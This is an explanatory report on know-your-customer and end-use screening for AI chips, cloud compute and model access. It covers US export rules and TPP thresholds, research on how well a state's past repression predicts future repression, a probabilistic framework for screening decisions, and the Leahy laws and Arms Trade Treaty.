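# End-Use Screening and Know-Your-Customer Controls for AI Chips, Cloud Computing and Models

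## What is screened, by whom, and at what point

End-use screening means checking a customer, and the purpose the customer gives, before supplying something that could do harm in the wrong hands. The end user is whoever finally uses the item, and the end use is what they use it for. After screening, the seller or government can approve the supply, refuse it, or attach conditions. Governments have screened dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses, for decades. The US government has done the same with the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and American companies have typically needed a license to sell them to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those rules. They matter well beyond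 the United States because Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market, is American, and US export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country.

The usual tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks developed to verify their clients' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies adopt it for customers who rent large amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. At that time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced chips. A full check asks who the customer is, who owns it (up to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain) and what it intends to do. Registries and identity documents can usually establish who the customer is and, with more work, who owns it. No registry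 records intentions, so a seller has to judge them from the customer's own statement and its past conduct. When the customer is a state or a state-controlled company, past conduct provides most of the evidence.

### Chips, rented compute and access to a model

An AI chip often passes through several companies. The chip maker may sell it to a server builder, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the data center where the chip will run. Any of these sellers can refuse to pass it on. Each knows its own buyer but has to ask about that buyer's customers.

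In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the department had to ask Nvidia for its sales records to find out how many chips Megaspeed had bought, directly or through others. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singapore law enforcement. Unlike a seller, a government can refuse a license, send inspectors with police, or prosecute. But the "no sell" list could not stop any chips that had reached Megaspeed before June 2025.

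The basic weakness of screening hardware is that, as Egan and Heim put it, "once exported, chips cannot be retracted nor their end use controlled." US law can still punish a later buyer, but that does not bring the chips back. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* that US controls apply to the hardware in perpetuity. A foreign data center that knowingly buys chips exported without the proper license therefore breaks US law, even if the chips left the United States long before.

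Rented compute is different because the chips stay with the provider. The customer uses them over a network and receives no hardware, software or technology. For that reason, BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover the service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A November 2026 rule changed this for large amounts of AI compute. A cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows how much each customer uses, and it can end access at any stage. It does not necessarily know what the customer is computing. Ending access also stops only future work, because the customer keeps any model it has already trained and copied out.

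Some data centers merely house servers that belong to a tenant, and these see less. Greenberg Traurig's advice to them is largely about paperwork:

- check who owns the tenant;
- collect certificates that the tenant will not build military or surveillance AI;
- reserve rights to audit the tenant and to end the contract;
- compare the tenant's press statements with what it certified.

A host with those clauses can evict a tenant. The tenant may then move its chips to a less curious landlord.

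Access to models is the newest of the three products. A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's service and gets answers, while the parameters (the numbers that make up the model) stay with the developer. The developer can see what customers ask for, which no chip maker can do, and can close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Like a chip that has been shipped, it cannot be withdrawn by its developer, but unlike a chip, it can be copied almost for free.

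Closing a customer's account does not take back the model answers the customer has already collected. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had used distilled US models to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. If the allegation is right and the US models were closed, their developers could have shut every account involved, but Moonshot would still have had the model it trained.

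With so many intermediaries, sellers increasingly have to vouch for their customers' customers. When the US government revised its policy on certain chips for China in January 2026, it required the Chinese importer to run KYC checks on its own users, including remote ones (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). If the end user sells AI as a service, the exporter must also verify a commitment not to transfer model weights without disclosure, according to Mayer Brown (2026). This arrangement is awkward because part of the checking falls to a company whose own conduct is in question.

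### Repression, hostile military use and diversion

A record of misuse is documented past conduct that bears on what a buyer will do next. What a screener can infer from it depends on the kind of record.

A record of repression concerns what a state does to people under its control. KPMG's (2022) summary of the first US chip rule listed surveillance "of persecuted ethnic minorities" among the uses of the controlled products. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the best-known case.

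A record of hostile military use means a record of using force against other countries, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American argument for keeping chips from China relies less on such a record than on China's aims. When it revised the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that China wants the chips to build AI models that will help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Aims are weaker evidence than past actions, but a screener who waited for hostile use would act too late.

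A record of diversion is a history of passing goods to a user or place other than the one declared. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over Supermicro servers smuggled to China, Tom's Hardware reported. Megaspeed is so far only under suspicion. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went on elsewhere, and the US Justice Department has an open criminal investigation. The company told NPR and other outlets that its business is lawful.

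Screening for repression requires a different forecast from screening for diversion. If a police ministry with a record of repression buys chips, the worry is that it will use them as it intended, in the building it named, where an inspector would find every chip in its rack. The screener has to forecast the ministry's purposes, which may well last as long as the government does, and local law may permit all of them.

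If the buyer is a trading company that has diverted goods before, its own purposes hardly matter, because it will never use the chips itself. The screener has to predict where the chips will go, based on who is behind the company, how much a prohibited buyer would pay, and how easily a server can be moved across the next border. An inspection does help in this case, because a missing chip is evidence of diversion.

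A smuggler whose company is blacklisted can register another one, whereas a repressive ministry is hard to replace. That is one reason to assign diversion risk to places as well as to firms. The Korea Times reported that the November 2026 rule singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The phrase does not refer to how those governments treat their own citizens.

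### From past conduct to actual use

Whichever record a screener starts from, the reasoning follows the same three steps, any of which can be wrong. The screener infers from the buyer's past behavior that it probably intends something similar now, judges that the item would let it act on that intention, and concludes that it will use the item that way.

A buyer's past conduct is an imperfect guide to its intentions. Governments fall and companies change owners, so the people responsible for a bad record may no longer be in charge. A health ministry can belong to the same state as the secret police and have no part in the secret police's plans. A clean record can also mislead, because the buyer may never have had the means to do harm.

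Even a hostile buyer may gain nothing from a sale if it already has something as good or would get too little to matter. Egan and Heim thought that a small number of controlled chips in China would be of little concern because they would offer no advantage over what China could already do, but warned that a buyer could pool chips that arrived one at a time. Large quantities are a greater concern. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that China's output of AI chips would be only 1–4% of American production in 2025. On that estimate, imported chips would add to China's total instead of replacing domestic ones.

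A data center that could run a surveillance network may only ever be used to recommend videos, so screeners have to judge likely use as well as capability. The Institute for Progress found that recent generations of AI chips have stayed in use for training leading models for about four years. This makes the judgment harder, because anyone who approves a shipment is forecasting how the chips will be used for at least four years, possibly under a government or an owner that nobody has screened.

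A screener can be certain about past conduct and still be unsure of the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the screener gives each of the three steps an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A seller may still reasonably refuse the sale at even odds, or at a much lower probability if the harm would be grave.

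### Measuring capability: total processing performance

Regulators have put a number on the capability step. US chip rules set their thresholds in total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is how many trillions of times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks consist mostly of this operation. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. So 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), and TPP is that speed times the bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying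 by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage.

If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The calculation must use the chip's speed on dense matrices, without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its other features. A chip that runs at 300 teraFLOPS with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800.

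Take Nvidia's Rubin, which is now going into full production. NVIDIA gives a preliminary dense speed of 17.5 petaFLOPS, or 17,500 teraFLOPS, on 8-bit numbers:

17,500 × 8 = 140,000 TPP

The 4-bit training figure of 35,000 teraFLOPS gives the same result. The 16-bit figure of 4,000 gives only 64,000, so the higher result applies. One Rubin chip is therefore at about 29 times the 4,800 threshold.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute sets its threshold at 12 million TPP for a data center's relevant customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. News reports translate this as about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, and the conversion is easy to check. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, but with an asterisk. A footnote in an older datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), explains that starred figures assume sparsity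 and that the dense speed is half as high. So:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 teraFLOPS

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The older datasheet rounds 1,979 up to 2,000, which makes 16,000 TPP per chip and exactly 750 chips. Anyone who overlooks the asterisk will get about 379. The H200 comes out the same as the H100, because it has the same processor with more memory. With newer chips the count falls quickly:

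| Nvidia chip | Dense speed that gives the highest TPP | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 teraFLOPS at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 9,000 teraFLOPS at 4 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 13,500 teraFLOPS at 4 bits | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 17,500 teraFLOPS at 8 bits | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in servers of eight, so eleven servers are enough to cross the line.

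TPP measures speed, so a TPP limit does not restrict how long the customer computes or on what. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at peak speed would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which a US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have begun to control closed models. At 8 bits it would need about half as long. Real clusters run below peak speed and would take longer. Egan and Heim had proposed a threshold on total operations instead, which a cloud provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills.

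## How well a state's past conduct predicts its future conduct

A screener who refuses a police ministry because it has repressed people is predicting that it will do so again. Political scientists have been testing such predictions for more than thirty years. Most of their work concerns repression, because human rights groups can interview its victims and witnesses. Diversion is harder to count, since the people who do it hide it and rename their companies.

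### How researchers score a government's record

No government publishes how many people it has tortured, so researchers rely on outside reports, including long-running yearly series from Amnesty International and the US State Department, which has described human rights conditions abroad since the 1970s. The Political Terror Scale converts each report into a score from 1, where the rule of law is secure and torture is rare, to 5, where state terror reaches the whole population. Coders look for political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings. They do not score wiretaps or cameras, which is a large gap for a seller of surveillance equipment, because a government that watches everyone and jails few people can still get a fairly good score.

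Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries by asking several specialists on each one the same questions about a given year. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for some specialists grading more harshly than others. V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty with its scores. Screeners should check this margin, because the ranges for two countries with different scores may overlap.

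Most datasets that compare human rights across countries give each country one score per year, and people produce the scores by hand, which is slow. Cordell, Clay and colleagues (2021) call the work tedious. As a first step toward speeding it up, they trained a program to extract specific allegations of abuse from the country reports.

Changes at the State Department have added to the delay. It released its human rights reports on 2024 in August 2025, months later than usual and nineteen months after any arrests made in January 2024. The reports were much shorter than earlier editions and dropped several standing topics, including freedom of assembly. These cuts can distort the scores that researchers derive from the reports, because coders with less text to read may find fewer abuses even where conditions have not improved. The Political Terror Scale scores the State Department's and Amnesty's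 accounts separately, so users can compare them. American licensing officers who don't make that comparison may be judging buyers on the shortened record alone.

### How long repression lasts

Poe and Tate (1994), in *Repression of Human Rights to Personal Integrity in the 1980s*, studied 153 countries with a model that has since become standard. Its general form is:

repression this year = a + b × repression last year + c × democracy + d × war + … + error

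The number b measures how much of last year's repression carries over. If b were 0.7 and nothing else changed, a one-point jump on the scale would leave 0.7 of a point the next year, 0.49 the year after, and about 0.24 after four years. The effect of a lasting condition such as democracy would instead build up over time, eventually reaching 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times its first-year effect.

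Poe and Tate found that past repression was associated with later repression. Democracy and involvement in civil or international war also had large effects, while economic development and population size had smaller ones. They found no reliable evidence that military control of the government made a difference, which is a reason for screeners to be cautious about treating military rule as a warning sign in itself.

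Torture shows strong continuity from year to year. Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore found that 93% of states accused of torture in one year face similar accusations in the next, according to Good Authority's *What stops the torture?* (2011). But torture is also the norm. By the same researchers' count, an average of 78% of governments tortured at least one person in any given year of the last quarter of the twentieth century. If that share holds steady while 7% of the accused states drop out each year, then about 25% of the others must join them each year (0.78 × 0.07 ÷ 0.22), which is the rate to compare with 93%.

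That difference is still wide, but it narrows with time. If the same two rates hold for four years, about as long as AI chips have stayed in use for training leading models, a state accused of torture today has an 83% chance of being accused in the fourth year, and a state with a clean record has a 61% chance. Whether a state has a record of torture therefore distinguishes buyers rather poorly over the life of a chip. The severity of the torture probably distinguishes them better, which is a reason to use a five-point scale.

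The four-year figures are based on the assumption that only last year's conduct matters, but earlier years seem to matter too. Davenport (1996), in *The Weight of the Past*, examined censorship and political restrictions in 51 countries from 1948 to 1982, using a model that gives each of several earlier years its own weight. Past democracy reduced repression for five years, and past dissent increased it for seven. Davenport described two explanations from earlier scholars. In the first, rulers look at present conditions and repress if it benefits them, so a screener could ignore the state's record. In the second, rulers act from habit, following standing procedures and reacting emotionally to earlier challenges. Davenport found both short-term and long-term influences, which suggests looking at both present conditions and the state's record.

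States do change their conduct, so a screener also needs to know when an old record no longer predicts future conduct. Davenport and Appel (2022), in *Stopping state repression*, studied 239 spells of large-scale violent repression between 1976 and 2006 to find what was associated with their ending. They describe repression as "sticky", meaning that it continues until something disrupts it. Democratization disrupted it, but they found little systematic effect from the other measures policymakers have tried, including economic sanctions, public shaming, international law and preferential trade agreements. Nonviolent movements drove democratization but had little direct effect on repression.

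A transition to democracy is therefore a good reason to give a buyer's record less weight, and a much better one than a promise in a trade agreement. The result also weakens the common argument that refusing a sale will push the buyer to reform. If sanctions seldom end repression, withholding chips probably won't either, so the case for refusing has to rest on limiting what the buyer can do.

### Predicting repression in data the model has not seen

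A model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, because some of the patterns it fits are accidental. To guard against this, Hill and Jones (2014) used cross-validation in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*. This method divides the data into parts, fits the model to all but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats until every part has been predicted. Their baseline model contained only national income per head and population, as they explain in a plain-language account, *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*. They tested whether adding causes of repression that other scholars had proposed improved the predictions. Few of the proposed causes helped much.

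Hill and Jones's second test used random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income per head is below a certain figure or whether there is a civil war. The trees learn from different random samples of the data, and the forest combines their answers. A forest can find thresholds and combinations of predictors that an ordinary regression misses unless the researcher specifies them. To see what a predictor contributed, Hill and Jones shuffled its values at random across the cases and measured how much accuracy fell.

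Democracy and civil war predicted abuse strongly, but Hill and Jones give little weight to either result because both predictors partly measure the abuse itself. A government that imprisons or kills large numbers of its political opponents soon ceases to count as a democracy. Scholars classify a conflict as a civil war once it has killed enough people, and many of the dead are civilians, whose deaths the measures of abuse may also count. A screener who finds that a country scores badly on both repression and democracy is therefore partly counting the same abuses twice.

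Several less direct predictors also helped predict abuse. These were independent courts, constitutional guarantees of a fair trial, a common law legal system, government revenue from natural resources and a large share of young people in the population. Disappearances and extralegal executions were harder to predict than torture and political imprisonment because they are rarer, but they are among the abuses a seller would most want to foresee.

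After finishing the paper, Hill and Jones tested several factors they had left out and found that economic sanctions predicted repression better than many of the domestic factors. They saw a policy lesson in this, because governments can change sanctions more easily than most of the other factors. But governments often impose sanctions on states that are already abusive, so sanctions may predict repression because they reflect a state's past abuses. In that case, a sanctions list would be a convenient and useful source for a screener, but the finding would not be evidence that lifting sanctions makes anyone safer.

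Hill and Jones did not include the previous year's repression in their baseline, so their comparison is of limited use to a screener. It measures how well a factor separates abusive governments from the rest, but a screener usually already knows what the government did last year and wants to know what the factor adds to that. Hill and Jones acknowledge that their analysis "cannot properly be called forecasting".

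*Toward Systematic Risk and Opportunity Assessment for Physical Integrity Rights* (Poe, Rost and Carey, 2006) used one year's data to pick out countries where repression was likely to rise in the next. Its preliminary results identified one group of countries several times more likely than others to get worse, and another where conditions favored improvement. Countries in the higher-risk group can still be unlikely to get worse. If 5% of countries got worse in an ordinary year, those at four times that risk would each have a 20% chance, and four out of five warnings would be false.

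The present government may also not survive, and political instability has proved hard to forecast. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) reported accurate forecasts of both civil wars and nonviolent reversals of democracy, with a five-category measure of regime type as the strongest predictor. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on more recent years and found that it performed relatively poorly. The uprisings in Arab autocracies did not fully explain the decline. Attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems, and the paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

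Their result concerns outbreaks of instability, so it does not show that repression has become less persistent. Newer models draw on more data. *Forecasting electoral violence* describes an ensemble of machine-learning models that combines each country's history of electoral violence with economic and digital indicators. The ensemble distinguished well between levels of risk on data not used to fit it, but the instability model also looked accurate at first, so this performance may not last.

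### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

Repression scores do not show what governments buy. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of trade deals in surveillance AI, chiefly facial recognition, from company announcements and news. They started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and confirmed 313 deals. Searches on the firms in that report raised the total to 1,377, and a search covering 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database raised it to 1,636. The deals run from 2008 to 2021 and link 36 exporting countries with 136 importers.

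China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States came second with 215. For most of the analysis the researchers kept only the 100 largest economies, which left 1,488 deals. China made 238 of those and the United States 211, so about 70% came from other exporters. The averages per importing country were:

| Average surveillance AI deals per importing country | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
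|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies did. The paper's claim that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it is relative to their imports of other frontier technologies, such as robotics. After allowing for distance and the size of the two economies, the researchers found that these governments were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import a given type of other frontier technology from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Autocracies and weak democracies were therefore about as likely as comparable mature democracies to buy surveillance AI, but less likely to buy other frontier technologies.

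Relative to its sales of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The equivalent US figure was indistinguishable from zero. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference, and US firms' own restrictions on sales apparently did not either. Three of the 23 US companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced bans on some or all sales to governments, the first in 2018. In deals made before the first ban, China was still about 17 points more likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies, though this estimate is less precise.

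The researchers then tested whether governments buy when they face unrest. For each autocracy and weak democracy, they compared years with more unrest to years with less, using a database of events drawn from the world's news and adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and they fell back afterward. The researchers found no such pattern in mature democracies, in imports of American surveillance AI, or in imports of other frontier technologies, but they found a similar one in purchases of Chinese arms.

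The estimate gives this account only limited support. In the simplest version it is 7.3 points with a standard error of 4.1, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the versions with more controls only just reach that level. The measure of unrest is also broad. One of the researchers' sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting activists who were planning a protest, so some years of "unrest" are partly years of crackdown. Hill and Jones found a similar overlap between civil war and repression.

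If the pattern is real, yearly scores come out too late for the sales that matter most, because the orders come in during the unrest and the score for that year is published the year after. A seller who reads the news about the buyer's country will know more than one who consults only a database.

Deals are also a poor guide to how buyers use the technology. Beraja and colleagues have contract values for only about 5% of the deals (the median is US$22.5 million for Chinese deals and US$21.5 million for the rest) and no count of cameras or other units. Some buyers are private firms, which the researchers include because such firms often buy on behalf of a government. The data also include deals that many people would approve of, such as a security system that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software that helped Brazil's federal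 police seize drug smugglers' assets. A list of contracts cannot provide evidence of political repression, so the researchers cite press reports on Myanmar, Uganda and Zambia for that possibility.

Electoral institutions deteriorated more in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. The researchers who found this do not claim that the purchases caused the deterioration, and suggest that both may come from a regime's effort to tighten its control. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar but less certain decline.

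They also report that 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter importers. The gap is large, but the numbers are small. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that improbable about 19% of the time.

### Turning a record into a probability

Research of this kind can tell a screener that a record matters. To decide about a particular buyer, the screener also needs to know how common misuse is among buyers in general. Bayes' rule combines the two:

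P(misuse, given a bad record) = P(bad record, given misuse) × P(misuse) ÷ P(bad record)

In a purely illustrative group of 1,000 prospective recipients, 20% would misuse the item. Of those who would misuse it, 80% have a bad record, compared with 15% of those who would not.

- The 200 misusers divide into 160 with a bad record and 40 without.
- The 800 others divide into 120 with a bad record and 680 without.

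Of the 280 recipients with a bad record, 160 (57%) would misuse the item. Of the 720 without one, 40 (about 6%) would. Both figures are far from the original 20%, but a screener who relies on the record would still be wrong about many buyers.

A seller who refuses everyone with a bad record stops four out of five misusers. The 40 who get through might include new governments, governments that lacked the means for misuse until now, and governments so closed that no monitor could report what they did. The seller also turns away 120 buyers who would have caused no trouble. These could include hospitals or universities in repressive states, governments that have reformed, and governments that look bad partly because a free press reports their abuses.

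The answer depends heavily on the starting rate, even if the record is exactly as informative as before:

| Share of all recipients who would misuse | With a bad record | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 1% |
| 20% | 57% | 6% |
| 50% | 84% | 19% |

In practice, screeners do not know the base rate of misuse, because undiscovered misuse is not counted and a seller who refuses every flagged buyer never learns how many would have complied.

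A second database can also mislead if it relies on the same sources as the first. In the example, a bad record multiplies the odds of misuse by 80 ÷ 15, or 5.3. If a fully independent, equally accurate source also gave the buyer a bad record, the odds would rise by the same factor again and the probability of misuse would reach 88%. But if both databases drew on the same State Department report, the second might add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 57%. Much of the human rights data comes from a few annual reports, so agreement between two scores is weaker evidence than it looks.

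### Weighing the harm against the benefit

A probability of 57% does not settle whether to sell. That depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability of misuse, H the harm that the supply would add if the buyer misused the item, and B the benefit if the buyer did not. The simple rule is to refuse when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

The seller should therefore refuse whenever p is greater than B ÷ (B + H). If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 25%. In the illustration, a seller would then refuse the marked buyers, for whom p is 57%, and supply the rest, for whom p is 6%.

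If one good sale has a benefit of 1 and one bad sale a harm of 3, supplying all 1,000 recipients yields a net benefit of 800 − 600 = 200. Refusing the marked ones yields 680 − 120 = 560, so screening is well worth doing here, even though it wrongly refuses 120 recipients.

The record changes the decision only if the harm is between 0.75 and 17 times the benefit. Below that range, the rule would approve even the marked buyers, and above it, the rule would refuse even the unmarked ones. So screeners who agree about a country's past can still disagree about a sale, because one of them may think the possible harm so serious that they would refuse the sale whatever the record.

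H includes only the harm that this supply would add, so it is smaller if the buyer could get an equally good item elsewhere. The people harmed are seldom those who benefit. A seller that counts its own revenue in B but leaves the buyer's prisoners out of H will approve nearly every sale, which is one reason governments do not leave the decision to sellers. Export laws usually state their thresholds in words such as "risk" rather than numbers.

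The threshold is also higher for rented compute than for chips, because only a cloud provider can cut the customer off. If doing so would prevent half the harm, H falls from three times the benefit to one and a half times, and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. A customer with a 30% chance of misuse would then be too risky for a chip seller but acceptable to a cloud provider that monitors the customer's use.

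## How export law weighs a recipient's human rights record

Lawmakers have long had to set thresholds of this kind for weapons, riot gear and spying equipment, using terms such as "clear risk", "overriding risk" or "unacceptable risk". Depending on the law, officials might assess a whole state, one police battalion or a single shipment.

### The Leahy laws

A bad record has its most direct effect under the US laws on military aid, the first versions of which Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored in the 1990s. These laws bar the State and Defense Departments from assisting any unit of a foreign security force if credible information links it to a gross violation of human rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), officials mainly check for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape under color of law (by someone using official authority).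 They treat "credible information" as "a low evidentiary standard", meaning information reliable enough to act on.

Officials applying these laws judge what a unit has done and do not have to predict what it will do. A battalion that has tortured prisoners cannot receive American radios, even if radios would play no part in torture and its commander has promised to stop. Resuming aid also depends on what has already happened. The State Department may resume it if the foreign government "is taking effective steps" to bring the responsible members to justice. The Defense Department's condition sounds stricter ("all necessary corrective steps"), but the Secretary of Defense can also waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, which the Secretary of State cannot do.

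Because the Leahy laws apply to units, an army's medical corps does not lose aid over what its military police did. But governments can reorganize units. *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* (Keith and Uppal, 2025) describes a Salvadoran police unit with documented extrajudicial killings in 2017. US aid reportedly continued until El Salvador disbanded the unit in 2018. Several of its officers then moved to a new unit, which later also received US support.

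The list of violations leaves a gap for AI because, like the Political Terror Scale, it does not include surveillance.

Leahy vetting also doesn't cover purchases a government makes with its own money, because the executive branch reads "assistance" as aid paid for with American funds. The United States authorized $157.5 billion of direct commercial arms sales in fiscal year 2023, all of it outside the Leahy laws, according to *State Can Improve Response to Allegations of Civilians Harmed* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. A police force that bought its own AI servers would not be vetted either. An older provision does cover commercial arms sales, but it applies only to a government with "a consistent pattern of gross violations", so officials have to condemn a whole state before it has any effect.

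### What audits of Leahy vetting have found

Vetting begins at the US embassy and usually continues in Washington. It works only if officials know which unit will receive the aid. They cannot know this in advance for some of the aid to Egypt, Israel, Jordan and Ukraine, because of its volume or form. The State Department therefore has to give each of these governments a list of barred units and obtain its written agreement to keep the aid from them. By February 2025, GAO reported, the process had identified 11 barred units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan and three in Egypt. Keith and Uppal noted that there were apparently none in Israel.

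Israel's cases go through a different procedure. Josh Paul, a former State Department official and critic of US policy, described it in Hudson's October 2025 Washington Post article, *Classified US Report Finds Backlog*. Normally one official's objection is enough to withhold aid from a unit. For Israel, a working group must agree by consensus that a gross violation occurred, and the Secretary of State must then approve a finding that the unit is ineligible.

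The number of officials who must agree can affect the outcome more than the evidence does. Suppose five officials review a case, and each has an independent 60% chance of concluding that the unit is guilty. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, while the chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Real officials talk to each other, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but requiring one finding of guilt or five would still give very different results on identical files.

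In April 2024 the State Department announced that five Israeli units had committed gross human rights violations and that four had remedied them. Senator Van Hollen's office complained that the fifth, the Netzah Yehuda battalion, remained eligible for U.S. military aid although the department had not yet decided whether Israel's remedy was effective. The department later accepted Israel's measures for that battalion too.

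The State Department's inspector general then examined how the department handles aid it cannot trace to a unit. Two officials told Hudson that the classified report had found "many hundreds" of potential Israeli violations in Gaza awaiting review. McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, put the backlog at more than 12 years. Charles Blaha (2026), who once ran the office in charge of the vetting, argues in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception" to the Leahy Law* that the department has in effect exempted Israel from the law.

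The problem extends beyond Israel. Nearly half of US diplomatic posts did not respond to a yearly requirement to certify whether their host country received untraceable aid, according to *Aiuti militari Usa a Israele*, a second-hand account of the inspector general's report by the Italian outlet L'Antidiplomatico. Weak paperwork dates back to at least 2013, when GAO recommended that every embassy have written vetting procedures that met the laws' requirements.

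Outsiders can check few of the decisions to deny units aid. Keith and Uppal counted 113 units that the State Department had publicly named as ineligible by May 2025, while former officials told them that thousands were ineligible. Part of the gap arises because officials who cannot agree on a unit suspend its aid without formally rejecting it, and the law does not require them to disclose suspensions. Suspension stops the aid, which is the law's purpose, but outsiders cannot learn from the case.

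No one knows how often vetted units went on to commit abuses, because agencies do not monitor how recipients use American arms. GAO found that the two monitoring programs mainly check whether equipment is where it should be and properly stored. The State Department has told Congress of only one substantial violation of end-use terms under the main arms export law. In that case, the Central African Republic diverted US vehicles to a third party in 2021.

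In 2023 the department began collecting reports of civilians harmed with American arms. By April 2025 it had 634, of which 571 were still in the first stage of analysis. Officials estimated that each case would take about 100 hours. At that rate, five full-time staff working 2,000 hours a year each would need almost six years to clear those 571, even if no new reports arrived.

### Clear risk and overriding risk

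Other laws require officials to judge what will happen if they approve an export. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers conventional weapons from warships to rifles, along with their ammunition and parts. More than 110 states have joined, but the United States signed the treaty and never ratified it. Article 6 prohibits a transfer outright if the exporting state knows, when it authorizes the transfer, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, though few governments will admit to knowing this.

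Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty applies to exports that Article 6 does not prohibit. The exporting state must assess, objectively and without discrimination, whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights or humanitarian law. The treaty does not list the evidence required, but the exporting state must take account of information from the importing state. It must also consider measures that would reduce the risk, such as a joint program with the buyer. If an "overriding" risk remains, it must refuse the export.

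The treaty does not define "overriding", and its members read the word differently. Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse a sale if harm was more likely than not. New Zealand reads it as "substantial" risk, which may be a lower threshold. Others weigh the risk against the sale's benefits to peace and security, so they might allow a sale even when abuse is probable.

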